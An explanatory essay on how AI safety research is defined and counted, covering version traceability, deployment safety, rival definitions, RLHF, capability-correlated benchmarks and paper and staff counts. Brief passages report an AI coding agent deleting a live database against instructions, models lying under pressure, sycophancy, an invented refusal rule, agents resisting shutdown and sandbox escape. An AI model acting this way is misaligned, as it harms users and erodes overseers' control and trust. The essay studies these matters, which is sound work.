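| Labels for different versions | 9 |
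| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of a fixed version that customers can select | 5 |
| A public list of which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| The exact name of the version it evaluated | 1, in part |
| A way to trace an answer back to the evaluation of that version | 0 |

Most of these companies do publish safety tests. In its forty-page report on GPT-5, for example, OpenAI names the tested models only as "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", and doesn't say whether it tested the version dated 7 August 2025 that customers can select. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic came closest to fully linking its results to the released model, because it stated that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest from several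 internal versions, including some without safeguards.

One person scored the providers, although a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores are based on public documents and standard access, so a company with excellent internal records could still do badly. The scores do not show that deployed systems are less safe than the tested ones.

Better records are technically possible. Replicate, which hosts models, labels each model version with a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes whenever the files do. Abraham and Bucknall say this lets an evaluator verify later that the model is identical. That seems slightly too strong, because the customer still has to trust that Replicate is running the files that match the code.

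Contracts may also hinder researchers. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting independent performance tests. Cohere explicitly forbids them, but the other five have broader rules against using the service to compete, which might or might not apply to a researcher.

Deployed systems can still be studied, though few published safety papers deal with deployment. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models as email assistants that had to spot phishing, using 10 kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes for a model. One model let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails under one prompt and 97% under another. Litvak could identify the prompts' effect because he controlled them, unlike the ICML researchers, who studied systems that other companies ran.

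*The name is not the model*, a 2026 forum post, compared two routes to a model with the same name. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the recorded instructions. On the other route, none did. The model may have invented the rule, or hidden software may have added it. A customer may not be able to tell which, but the company that runs the system could investigate by checking its records and removing one component at a time.

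Updates also limit what research before release can establish. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another paper from ICML 2026, shows mathematically and in experiments that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes models that keep learning in use, as the 2016 cleaning robot might. The problem is more serious for these models because, within a few months, they would no longer be in the form that researchers studied before deployment.

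### The factory-gate fallacy

If safety depends so much on use, the organisations that use AI may need safety specialists of their own. *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong by a cybersecurity practitioner, argues that they do. It calls the belief that safety is finished where a product is made the "factory-gate fallacy". According to the essay, some specialists should work close to the model, but most of the work has to happen close to where the model is used.

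The essay's main evidence comes from nine industries, including aviation, finance and medical devices, where both operators and manufacturers have safety duties. A US bank, for instance, has to manage the risks of a financial model even if it bought the model. This is good evidence that operators need safety staff, but weaker evidence that most safety work belongs with them, because manufacturers in these industries also face strict requirements. Two of the disasters the essay mentions as turning points, the Therac-25 radiation overdoses and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, involved serious design faults. The writer also credits the AI model Claude with helping to extend the argument from cybersecurity to the other eight fields, and does not look for industries that fit it badly.

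The essay also cites a survey in which 74% of organisations with AI agents serving customers had shut down or rolled back an agent. Among those with the most mature oversight, the figure was 81%. The writer infers that better oversight finds more failures. That may be true, but a company might also have improved its oversight because an agent had already failed.

In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. Replit then separated its development environment from the live system. This fix came from the supplier, which could protect many customers at once, although the essay presents the case as a lesson for organisations that use AI. The case supports deployment engineering, but it doesn't show that each customer needs its own specialist.

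Much of the work that *Don't just aim for frontier labs* recommends would not count as research under the OECD's definition. But the essay is about where to employ people, and its conclusion does not depend on what their work is called.

The writer makes an exception for attacks that could kill very large numbers of people, including attacks with biological weapons. For these, model refusals and developer testing must come first, because nobody downstream could undo the harm. The essay calls such attacks a small share of the problem, but they include much of what matters most to people who define AI safety by existential catastrophe.

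## Defining the field by its aim: the 2025 proposal and its rivals

Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from a model or its deployment, whatever the type of harm or the method. Their definition therefore doesn't require deciding whether safety is a property of the model or of its deployment. They expect that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but argue that the same researchers often use a narrower concept in practice.

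The definition covers a good deal of research on systems in use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include detectors that screen a running model's inputs and outputs, ways of steering a model while it generates an answer, watermarks for machine-written text, and proposals for audits throughout a system's life. But research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on how AI could help people flourish, counts only if it also aims to reduce harm.

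### Two tests for a definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. In their view, a good definition should explain what makes the typical research programmes of AI safety a single field, and it should help reduce the harm AI causes. A definition can reduce harm only indirectly, by setting the field's boundaries, which influence research priorities and policy.

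The 2025 paper compares its proposal with two rival definitions. One limits AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the other treats it as a branch of safety engineering that uses the same methods.

According to the 2025 proposal, limiting the field to catastrophes fails the first test because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and does not depend on the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so a definition that separates the two hides their common cause. The engineering definition excludes theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to harm people, which is central to the field but doesn't use an engineer's methods.

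For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The first ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. The other two rank projects the same way, but one first excludes those that don't concern catastrophes, and the other excludes those that don't use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn of gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiments on present models, and under the catastrophic definition only the team that linked its results to future systems would count as doing safety research.

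The comparison of communities favours a broad field by assuming that its projects are ranked correctly. Someone who ranks all projects correctly can't do worse than someone who ranks only some of them correctly, but a broad definition doesn't make anyone's ranking correct. The funders of a broad field have to compare biased hiring software with a small chance of human extinction, and they may choose whatever is easiest to measure. A specialised field avoids this comparison, though it wastes its effort if its subject turns out not to matter. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first in a broad field if it had the most merit, though they suspect it doesn't. Researchers disagree about whether it does, so a promise to rank by merit won't reassure those who fear catastrophe most.

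### A separate name for existential safety

Critch, a researcher on existential risk from AI, argued for specialisation in a 2020 overview of research areas. He uses "AI safety" for getting AI systems to avoid risks of any kind, including car crashes. He uses "AI existential safety" for preventing risks as grave as human extinction, and "alignment" for getting a system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. He agrees with the 2025 proposal that AI safety is broad, but he wants existential risk to have its own name so that it gets direct attention and people do not confuse it with the safety of self-driving cars.

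Critch also thinks that alignment research is not enough for existential safety, because it usually deals with one person and one AI system, while the world has many of both. He scored ten research areas by how much they help existential safety. Accountability and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) each got 8 out of 10, and fairness got 6. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason and act, got 3. Learning people's preferences and robustness to changed conditions each got 1.

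Critch rates robustness low because companies need it to sell products and would mostly use any progress to deploy AI faster. He rates fairness higher because research on it shows that companies can meet a demand the public makes of their technology. A company will find it harder to dismiss a new rule as impossible if the necessary methods already exist than if they are ten years away. Critch emphasises that the scores are subjective, and he did not defer to other researchers in choosing them.

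His scores support the claim that work on social harm and work on catastrophe belong together, but he arrived at them by treating existential safety as a separate goal. Ranking the same areas by all the harm they prevent would probably put robustness much higher, since it helps to avoid car crashes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their arguments apply to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. But they don't show that a specialty within a broad field would do damage. Cancer research, for example, has its own experts and funders and is still part of medicine.

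The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has published an *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*. It covers analysis of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and technical research that could, if it succeeded, help reduce that risk to extremely low levels. Its examples include protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks, so it doesn't exclude deployment as such.

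Work to stop self-driving cars from colliding, prevent racial discrimination in predictions of reoffending, or make AI more competent does not automatically count as AI safety research. It can still qualify if it is part of a coherent plan to generalise the work and apply it against existential risk. This clause keeps useful research from being excluded merely because it starts with an everyday problem. It also permits the gatekeeping described above, because two identical experiments can be classified differently depending on the plans behind them.

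### How much a "safe system" has to avoid

Long before language models, safety engineers had agreed that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from this definition. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how likely and severe the harm is, and on where people use the system.

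They argue that "safety" has since undergone concept creep, a process the psychologist Nick Haslam described in 2016. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one, but later came to include milder acts and new settings, such as offices and the internet. The meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded in the same two directions, to less severe harm, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction.

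Fearnley and Habli don't say whether this wider concept of safety is progress. It encourages developers to look for more ways a system can do harm, and to state in its safety case which ones they have addressed, but it can also overload the field. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US agency for workplace safety also having to prevent discrimination and look after workers who lose their jobs.

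Whether the concept has crept depends on where one starts. For a safety engineer, extinction is the recent addition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose the catastrophic definition but say it is as old as the phrase "AI safety" itself. If so, car crashes were added to the concept later. Each side therefore has some claim to the original meaning, but the history can't settle which meaning is best.

### Training from human feedback

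Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a hard case for a definition by aim, because people have used it for very different purposes. A model writes several answers to a request, and people rank them. A second model learns from the rankings to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. The method is useful because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't easily have written.

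Paul Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as alignment research between 2017 and 2020, and it became a standard part of commercial language models. According to *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), which criticises RLHF as a route to safety, AI companies and researchers often claim that it makes these models helpful, harmless and honest.

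In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his reasons for working on RLHF. He had seen it as a "basic solution" (quoted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*) that would make it easier to work on harder problems. One of these is debate, in which an AI system defends its answer against another system while a person who couldn't check the answer alone judges who wins. It makes sense to have a working way of training models on human judgement before trying to improve that judgement. But Christiano didn't consider all RLHF research beneficial, and he warned against equating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment.

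The main objection is that RLHF made AI products better and so accelerated the race to build more powerful systems. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, by setting Google and Microsoft against each other and raising OpenAI's valuation. The commenter credited RLHF with most of this, calling it approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. This is an exaggeration, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on a newer model than GPT-3.

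Christiano thought RLHF had made little commercial difference so far, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. A reply in the same discussion added that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would probably have come up with RLHF or something equally good anyway.

The disagreement is therefore largely about what would have happened without the early alignment research. Suppose the $10 billion figure is right, but there was an 80% chance that someone else would have made an equally successful product at about the same time. The expected effect of the research is then still $2 billion. Anyone judging the research would have to weigh that against its benefit to later alignment research, which is much harder to put in dollars.

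Under a definition by aim, Christiano's project was safety research even if it did more harm than good, just as a failed drug trial is medical research. A product team that uses RLHF only to make answers more popular is not doing safety research, even if the model also becomes less abusive. This is a reasonable way to classify projects, but it doesn't help funders much, because applicants describe their own aims.

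### Defining safety by what capability does not explain

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define AI safety research by measurement instead of intentions, as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general advances in capability. The title refers to presenting such advances as progress on safety. They blame this practice on companies that want to look responsible, researchers who want grants, and a habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety work.

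To find out which safety benchmarks (standard tests) are separable, they first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They put all the results on a common scale and calculated the weighted sum of results along which the models differed most:

capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's standardised result on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight of that benchmark. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. The researchers then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

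ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on safety, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 80%. The general ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low.

| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
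|---|---|
| People's preferences between models' answers (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Bias in answers to ambiguous questions (BBQ Ambiguous) | −37.3% |
| The same, once the question makes the answer clear (BBQ Disambiguated) | 76.8% |
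| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Avoidance of flattery (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Higher scores mean greater safety in every row, so a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse. About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability, including the two that measure whether people like a model's answers, which is what RLHF trains for. By this definition, much of the work on alignment with human preferences is not safety research.

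The conclusion doesn't follow for every use of the method. Suppose more capable models already refuse more dangerous requests, and a new way of training doubles every model's refusal rate. The ranking stays the same, so the correlation does too, although every model has become safer. Researchers can detect the improvement by testing the same model with and without the new training. Ren and colleagues know this but don't trust people to keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because building a more capable model also raises the score. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the training failed to reduce harm.

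Their analysis of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, shows that a benchmark can measure calibration largely separately from accuracy. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds p(1 − p) to the calibration error, where p is the share of right answers. The first model therefore scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, a difference due entirely to accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

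### What later measurements found

Several later studies also found that safety doesn't simply come with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate about facts but less honest, with a correlation of −59.9% between computing power and honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety.

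Newer models don't seem to have changed this. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on the average harm score, where higher is safer.

A system can appear safer merely by becoming more competent. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), a study of models that plan a robot's actions, reports that the rate of safe plans is roughly the rate of workable plans multiplied by a measure of safety awareness. Between a small Llama model and one more than 100 times larger, workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while safety awareness rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying these gives about 0.2% safe plans for the small model and 27% for the large one. With no improvement in safety awareness, the large model would still have reached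 about 22%, so roughly four-fifths of the apparent gain in safety comes from a better ability to make workable plans.

Correlations like these can be fragile. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, the models judged whether records of an agent's actions were unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. For the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe, the correlation was 0.85 with the first nine models but fell to 0.16 after more models were added. On the benchmark's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

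The benchmarks also leave out much of what safety engineers would measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate and ignore how severe the harm would be. A low correlation between a benchmark's scores and capability doesn't correct that omission.

A definition based on correlations would also change which work counts as safety research whenever the models changed. Ren and colleagues accept this, and want researchers to turn from problems that larger models will solve to those that will remain. That may be good advice for choosing a project, but the definition makes it hard to measure how much safety research exists, since a project could stop counting because another company had released a better model.

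### Six activities under six definitions

The definitions are easiest to compare on particular cases, as in the table below. The theorem proves that agents with a wide range of goals would resist being switched off. The output filter screens the answers of a model in public use. The staged release resembles that of GPT-2, with studies between the steps. The isolation fault is a wrong network setting that lets an agent out of its sandbox. The measurement of bias tests whether a model treats job applicants differently by race. The table gives the most plausible verdict under each definition, setting aside for now whether the activity is research.

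| Activity | Aims to reduce harm | Existential risk only | Safety engineering | Separable from capability | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about agents' goals | Yes | Yes | No | No benchmark | Yes | Yes |
| Training from human feedback | If safety is the purpose | Within a plan against existential risk | If it addresses a known hazard | Mostly no | Inventing it, but not training a product | If safety is the purpose |
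| Production output filter | Yes | If it blocks help with, say, a pandemic weapon | Yes | Probably, if it stops jailbreaks | No | Yes |
| Staged release | Yes | Not for a model like GPT-2 | The risk studies | No benchmark | No | The technical studies |
| Repair of a faulty isolation setting | Yes | If an escape could lead to existential catastrophe | Yes | No benchmark | No | Yes |
| Measurement of bias | Yes | Within a plan against existential risk | As part of a risk analysis | Depends on the benchmark | If separate from a product | Yes |

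Worrying about extinction is independent of thinking of safety research as something done before a system exists, though the same people may do both. A filter that stops a model from helping to start a pandemic can count as existential safety work but does not meet the narrow definition. The reverse is true of a study of bias in an experimental model that nobody plans to sell.

The 2016 agenda would exclude a filter against misuse, whereas the Singapore Consensus classifies it as control. The engineering definition rejects only the theorem outright. For bias measurement, the BBQ figures show that the separability test gives opposite results for two halves of the same benchmark.

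That test is least useful for classifying deployment engineering. A staged release changes who can use a model, and a repaired sandbox changes what the model can reach, so neither has to affect the model's benchmark scores. Ren and colleagues left out areas without established benchmarks, such as detecting unusual inputs. Their definition can't yet classify such work, but it doesn't exclude it from safety research.

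### Where a research project ends

All the deployment work in the table clearly has the aim that the definition requires. But the definition applies only to a "research project", and Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't say what makes something one. Suppose an engineer notices that a sandbox allows connections to the internet, corrects one line of its settings and checks that connections now fail. The repair is plainly meant to prevent harm, but it is too routine to count as research by the OECD's criteria.

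The work becomes research if the engineer then investigates why such settings are so often wrong, compares hundreds of them and develops a new tool that finds the faults automatically. Because it also has the right aim, it belongs to AI safety.

The two tests for a good definition support different conclusions about deployment engineering. The first concerns what unites a field of inquiry, which is a reason to leave routine repairs out. The second concerns reducing harm, which is a reason to include deployment engineering, because the people who run filters and sandboxes may know better than most researchers how these fail. Governments and funders that listened only to researchers would miss that knowledge. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, but they don't say where the engineers who operate the safeguards should go.

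## Counting safety research: how the definition changes the total

Counting safety research requires turning a definition into a rule for sorting thousands of papers. In recent counts, safety made up between about 3% and 12.5% of the research examined. Most of this difference comes from which papers the researchers started with. Little of it comes from whether deployment is treated as part of the field, because the counts at both ends of the range include it.

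### Eleven institutions and 1,178 papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected papers on generative AI, mostly on language models, that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Safety and reliability research made up about an eighth of the total:

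1,178 / 9,439 ≈ 12.5%

This definition covers research on models both before and after deployment. It includes research that identifies or reduces harm and research that makes models safer or more reliable. It also includes policy papers, so it is wider than even the broad definition of *technical* safety research.

The universities produced 795 of the safety papers, 11.5% of their output on generative AI, and the companies produced 383, or 15.1% of theirs. The row labelled "All Generative AI" in the published table leaves out the safety papers, so dividing by it would overstate the overall share as 14.3%.

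Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. On this measure, the average company paper had 78 citations and the average university paper had 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities, although OpenAI and Anthropic had published only 64 and 62 papers on generative AI in total.

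However, a single paper can change the citation totals substantially. The data omit about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, while all of OpenAI's other papers together had 17,709.

### How the papers were sorted by stage

The main finding is that the companies' safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which Strauss and colleagues regard as mostly pre-deployment work. Company research on bias has declined, and research on post-deployment risks has been a low priority throughout.

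To reach this result, they first kept only papers with at least one of a long list of words in the title or abstract, including "safety", "control" and "testing", which removed about half of the papers. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't really about safety, which was about two-thirds of the rest. Finally, they used a language model to put each remaining paper into one of eight categories, again based only on the title and abstract. The paper names three different OpenAI models for this work in different places, which would make the sorting hard to repeat exactly.

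Only two of the eight categories name a stage: "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)" and "Post-Deployment Risks and Model Traits". Testing and evaluation could belong to either stage, so Strauss and colleagues had two language models look for papers that used records from systems in real use, studies of users or live monitoring. The models classified about 15–35% of the testing papers as substantially about deployment and left a large portion unclassified. Claude, one of the two models, assigned most of the unclassified papers to the pre-deployment stage, but only "when pushed".

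Unclassified papers can make an estimate much less precise. Suppose that 40 of 200 testing papers clearly concern deployment, 80 clearly don't, and 80 can't be classified from their abstracts. The share that concerns deployment could then be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

Allowing only one category per paper causes another error. A study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, may concern both an effect on customers and a fault in training. Several papers on sycophancy and persuasion ended up under alignment and so counted as pre-deployment work. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and searched for such papers separately.

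Sorting by stage can also confuse when research is done with when it is used. Researchers may train a filter on stored conversations long before a launch, but the filter runs afterwards. A method for detecting signs of deception in a running model may count as interpretability, which has no stage in this scheme. The sorting therefore probably understates how much published research could help the people who run AI systems.

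In 2024, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mapped companies' safety papers and avoided the problem by including only technical research before deployment. Strauss and colleagues reused part of that collection and say their results broadly confirm the shift in emphasis that the mapping found. But the mapping can't show whether companies neglect deployment, because it excluded that work.

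### The gaps in high-risk uses

To look for neglected risks, Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to eight areas. After adjusting for authorship, they found 67 company papers (about 4% of the company total) and 217 university papers (about 6% of the university total).

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share also classed as safety research |
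|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commerce, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

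The 4% is a share of all research on generative AI, not just safety research. Most of the medical papers, for instance, did not count as safety research. If the percentages in the last column apply to the adjusted figures, roughly 115 of the papers in the table concern safety. That is about a sixth of the 693 safety papers that remain after the same adjustment, so safety researchers pay these areas more attention than the 4% suggests.

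The total also depends on the search terms. The medical search used terms such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", and could easily miss a paper about patients who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis. The financial search would find a paper on predicting share prices that has nothing to do with harm.

Some gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of keywords. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to AI systems or on users who form relationships with them, although families had already sued a chatbot company over harm to teenagers. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which are central to deployment engineering.

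They attribute the gaps partly to commercial incentives, since a company that publishes evidence of harm may hurt its sales and help people who sue it. They also blame a philosophy of existential risk in which the model itself is the source of danger. Both explanations are plausible, but counting papers can't distinguish them from the simpler explanation that researchers outside the company lack data. A university researcher can test a model's alignment on a few rented computers, but studying its effect on millions of users requires data that only the company has.

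### The share of all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research Almanac*, maintained at Georgetown University, covers far more papers. The Observatory counts work as AI safety research if its main subject is how to make AI systems do their jobs well, and with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. Deployment is therefore part of the definition, and the Observatory explicitly includes monitoring and control, testing systems where people use them, and even training users.

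Its exclusions are less intuitive. It leaves out most research on protecting privacy in machine learning, and policy papers are less likely to qualify. It also leaves out studies that count safety papers. Research agendas don't qualify either, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which helped define the field in 2016, would normally be excluded.

The Emerging Technology Observatory labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote rules of thumb based on keywords and other clues. It kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as safety research. A classifier trained on the combined rules then sorted every English-language AI article in the collection. The Observatory describes the results as estimates, and an error of a fraction of a percentage point would change the total by thousands of articles.

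The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024. It doesn't state what share of AI research concerns safety, but its figures allow an estimate. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which the Emerging Technology Observatory gives as 21% of the world total. Chinese authors contributed to 459,932 AI articles of all kinds, or 25% of that total. Therefore:

safety articles ≈ 11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,000

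all AI articles ≈ 459,932 / 0.25 ≈ 1,840,000

safety share ≈ 56,000 / 1,840,000 ≈ 3%

The previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, found about 45,000 safety articles, or about 2% of AI research, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*. Safety research probably did grow faster than AI research as a whole, but some of the apparent increase may come from rounding and from improvements the Observatory made to its underlying data between the two editions.

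### Why 12.5% and 3% can both be right

The lower figure comes from the count that found about 48 times as many safety papers. It is low because those papers are a share of nearly two million articles, including ones on sorting crops by colour or planning delivery routes. About a tenth of all English-language AI research concerns medicine, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Much of that work is meant to make diagnoses more accurate, which alone doesn't meet the Observatory's definition of safety.

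Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI and chose institutions known for leading research. Both choices raise the share of safety research. The effect of choosing particular institutions is visible in the Observatory's data, where, under the same definition and classifier, safety makes up about 4.5% of articles with American authors and 7% of those with authors from Microsoft, compared with 1.5% for China.

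An invented example shows how the two results can both be true. Suppose researchers publish 100,000 AI papers, 5,000 of them on language models at leading institutions. If 12.5% of those 5,000 concern safety (625 papers) and 2.5% of the other 95,000 do (2,375 papers), the total is 3,000 safety papers, or 3% of all the papers.

Neither figure shows whether the world has enough safety research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research on the topic* treated the Observatory's earlier figure of 2% as a sign of misplaced priorities, even though safety's share would also fall if hospitals published thousands more papers on using AI to read X-rays, which would make nobody less safe. It would be better to compare the amount of safety research with the size of the problems still to be solved, but no count of papers can measure that size.

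### Conferences and peer-reviewed work

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a narrower definition. It covers every paper accepted by the three main machine learning conferences from 2019 onwards, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,328 of 55,794, or 4.2%, as safety research. It put fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate classes, so the total excludes many papers that Strauss and colleagues would count.

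The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so an average over the whole period is a poor guide to the current share. The Observatory's 3% is probably a poor guide for the same reason.

In this count, leaving out the groups closest to deployment engineering would reduce safety's share of the conference papers only from 4.2% to 3.7%. Those groups are safeguards (199 papers), monitoring (53) and control (9), together 261 papers, or about 11% of the safety papers. The largest groups are interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457.

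Even that overstates the effect of the narrow definition, since a researcher can invent a monitor without any connection to a product. The choice of definition therefore hardly changes the total number of conference papers. It would matter much more in a count of working hours at an AI company, where people spend their days running the safeguards.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh designed their review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, to show the variety of safety research, not its share of AI research. They searched for AI papers that contained words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", together with words for any stage from design to removal from service. The search ended on 1 November 2023. The databases returned 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added 117. After reading them, they kept 383.

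To qualify, a paper had to be mainly about AI, cite the need for safe AI as part of its motivation, and offer lessons beyond a single application. The last condition probably excludes much deployment work. For example, a careful study of how nurses use one hospital's warning system could save lives but tell readers little about AI in general.

The review sorts the papers into eight types of risk, and "lack of monitoring" is the second most common. Monitoring is rare in the conference count, but the two results may not conflict, because the two influential papers that the review gives as examples of this type are about interpretability. One tests whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affected a model's answer, can be trusted. The other looks for human concepts inside image recognition models. Such methods might help someone monitor a system, but neither paper is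 about watching a system in use. Similarly, the review's examples of research on "lack of control enforcement" are about training models from human feedback and from demonstrations, not about confining AI agents.

The most common type is noise and outliers, partly because the search included the word "robust", which statisticians have long used for methods that still work when some of the data are wrong.

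| Count | What qualifies | Where it looked | Period | Safety papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Technical and policy work on harm or reliability, at any stage | 9,439 generative AI papers from 11 institutions | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 (12.5%) |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | Work on making deployed systems function with few side effects | About 1.84 million AI articles in English | 2019 to 2024 | About 56,000 (3%) |
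| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Work on advanced AI and misalignment, without fairness or truthfulness | 55,794 papers at three conferences | 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 (4.2%) |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Work motivated by safety, with lessons beyond one application | 2,783 search results | Up to November 2023 | 383 (no share of AI research) |

### Counting people instead of papers

A count of staff could include people who never publish. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 620 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, with two half-time workers counting as one. An older model by the same writer had predicted 484. According to Longterm Wiki, the post found about 1,100 people in total, including those working on policy and other non-technical matters, up from about 400 in 2022.

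These figures depend on which organisations are listed and on guesses about what their staff do. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a reader asked why the lists included Google DeepMind but not other leading companies with safety teams, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The writer replied that he had guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff worked on AI safety, and that some of his guesses might be too high. He also agreed to add more companies to the non-technical list.

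Counting deployment work as safety research could change the total a lot. If a company had 40 people who invent safety techniques and 160 who run filters, investigate misuse and maintain sandboxes, its safety staff would number 40 or 200, depending on the definition. With a few companies like this, the choice of definition would change a world total of 620 more than better guesses about small non-profits would.

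A list of safety organisations also misses many people who do safety research elsewhere. In the conference count, only 150 of the 954 checkable safety papers from 2026 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. The check missed some links, but most of the growth still seems to come from researchers outside the organisations a headcount normally covers.

### Work that never becomes a paper

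Companies have little reason to publish most deployment engineering. An engineer who corrects a faulty sandbox setting has nothing new to report to a journal, and a detailed account of a working filter could help attackers get around it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* warns that commercial research may never be written up, and that nobody knows how much the unpublished work would change the figures.

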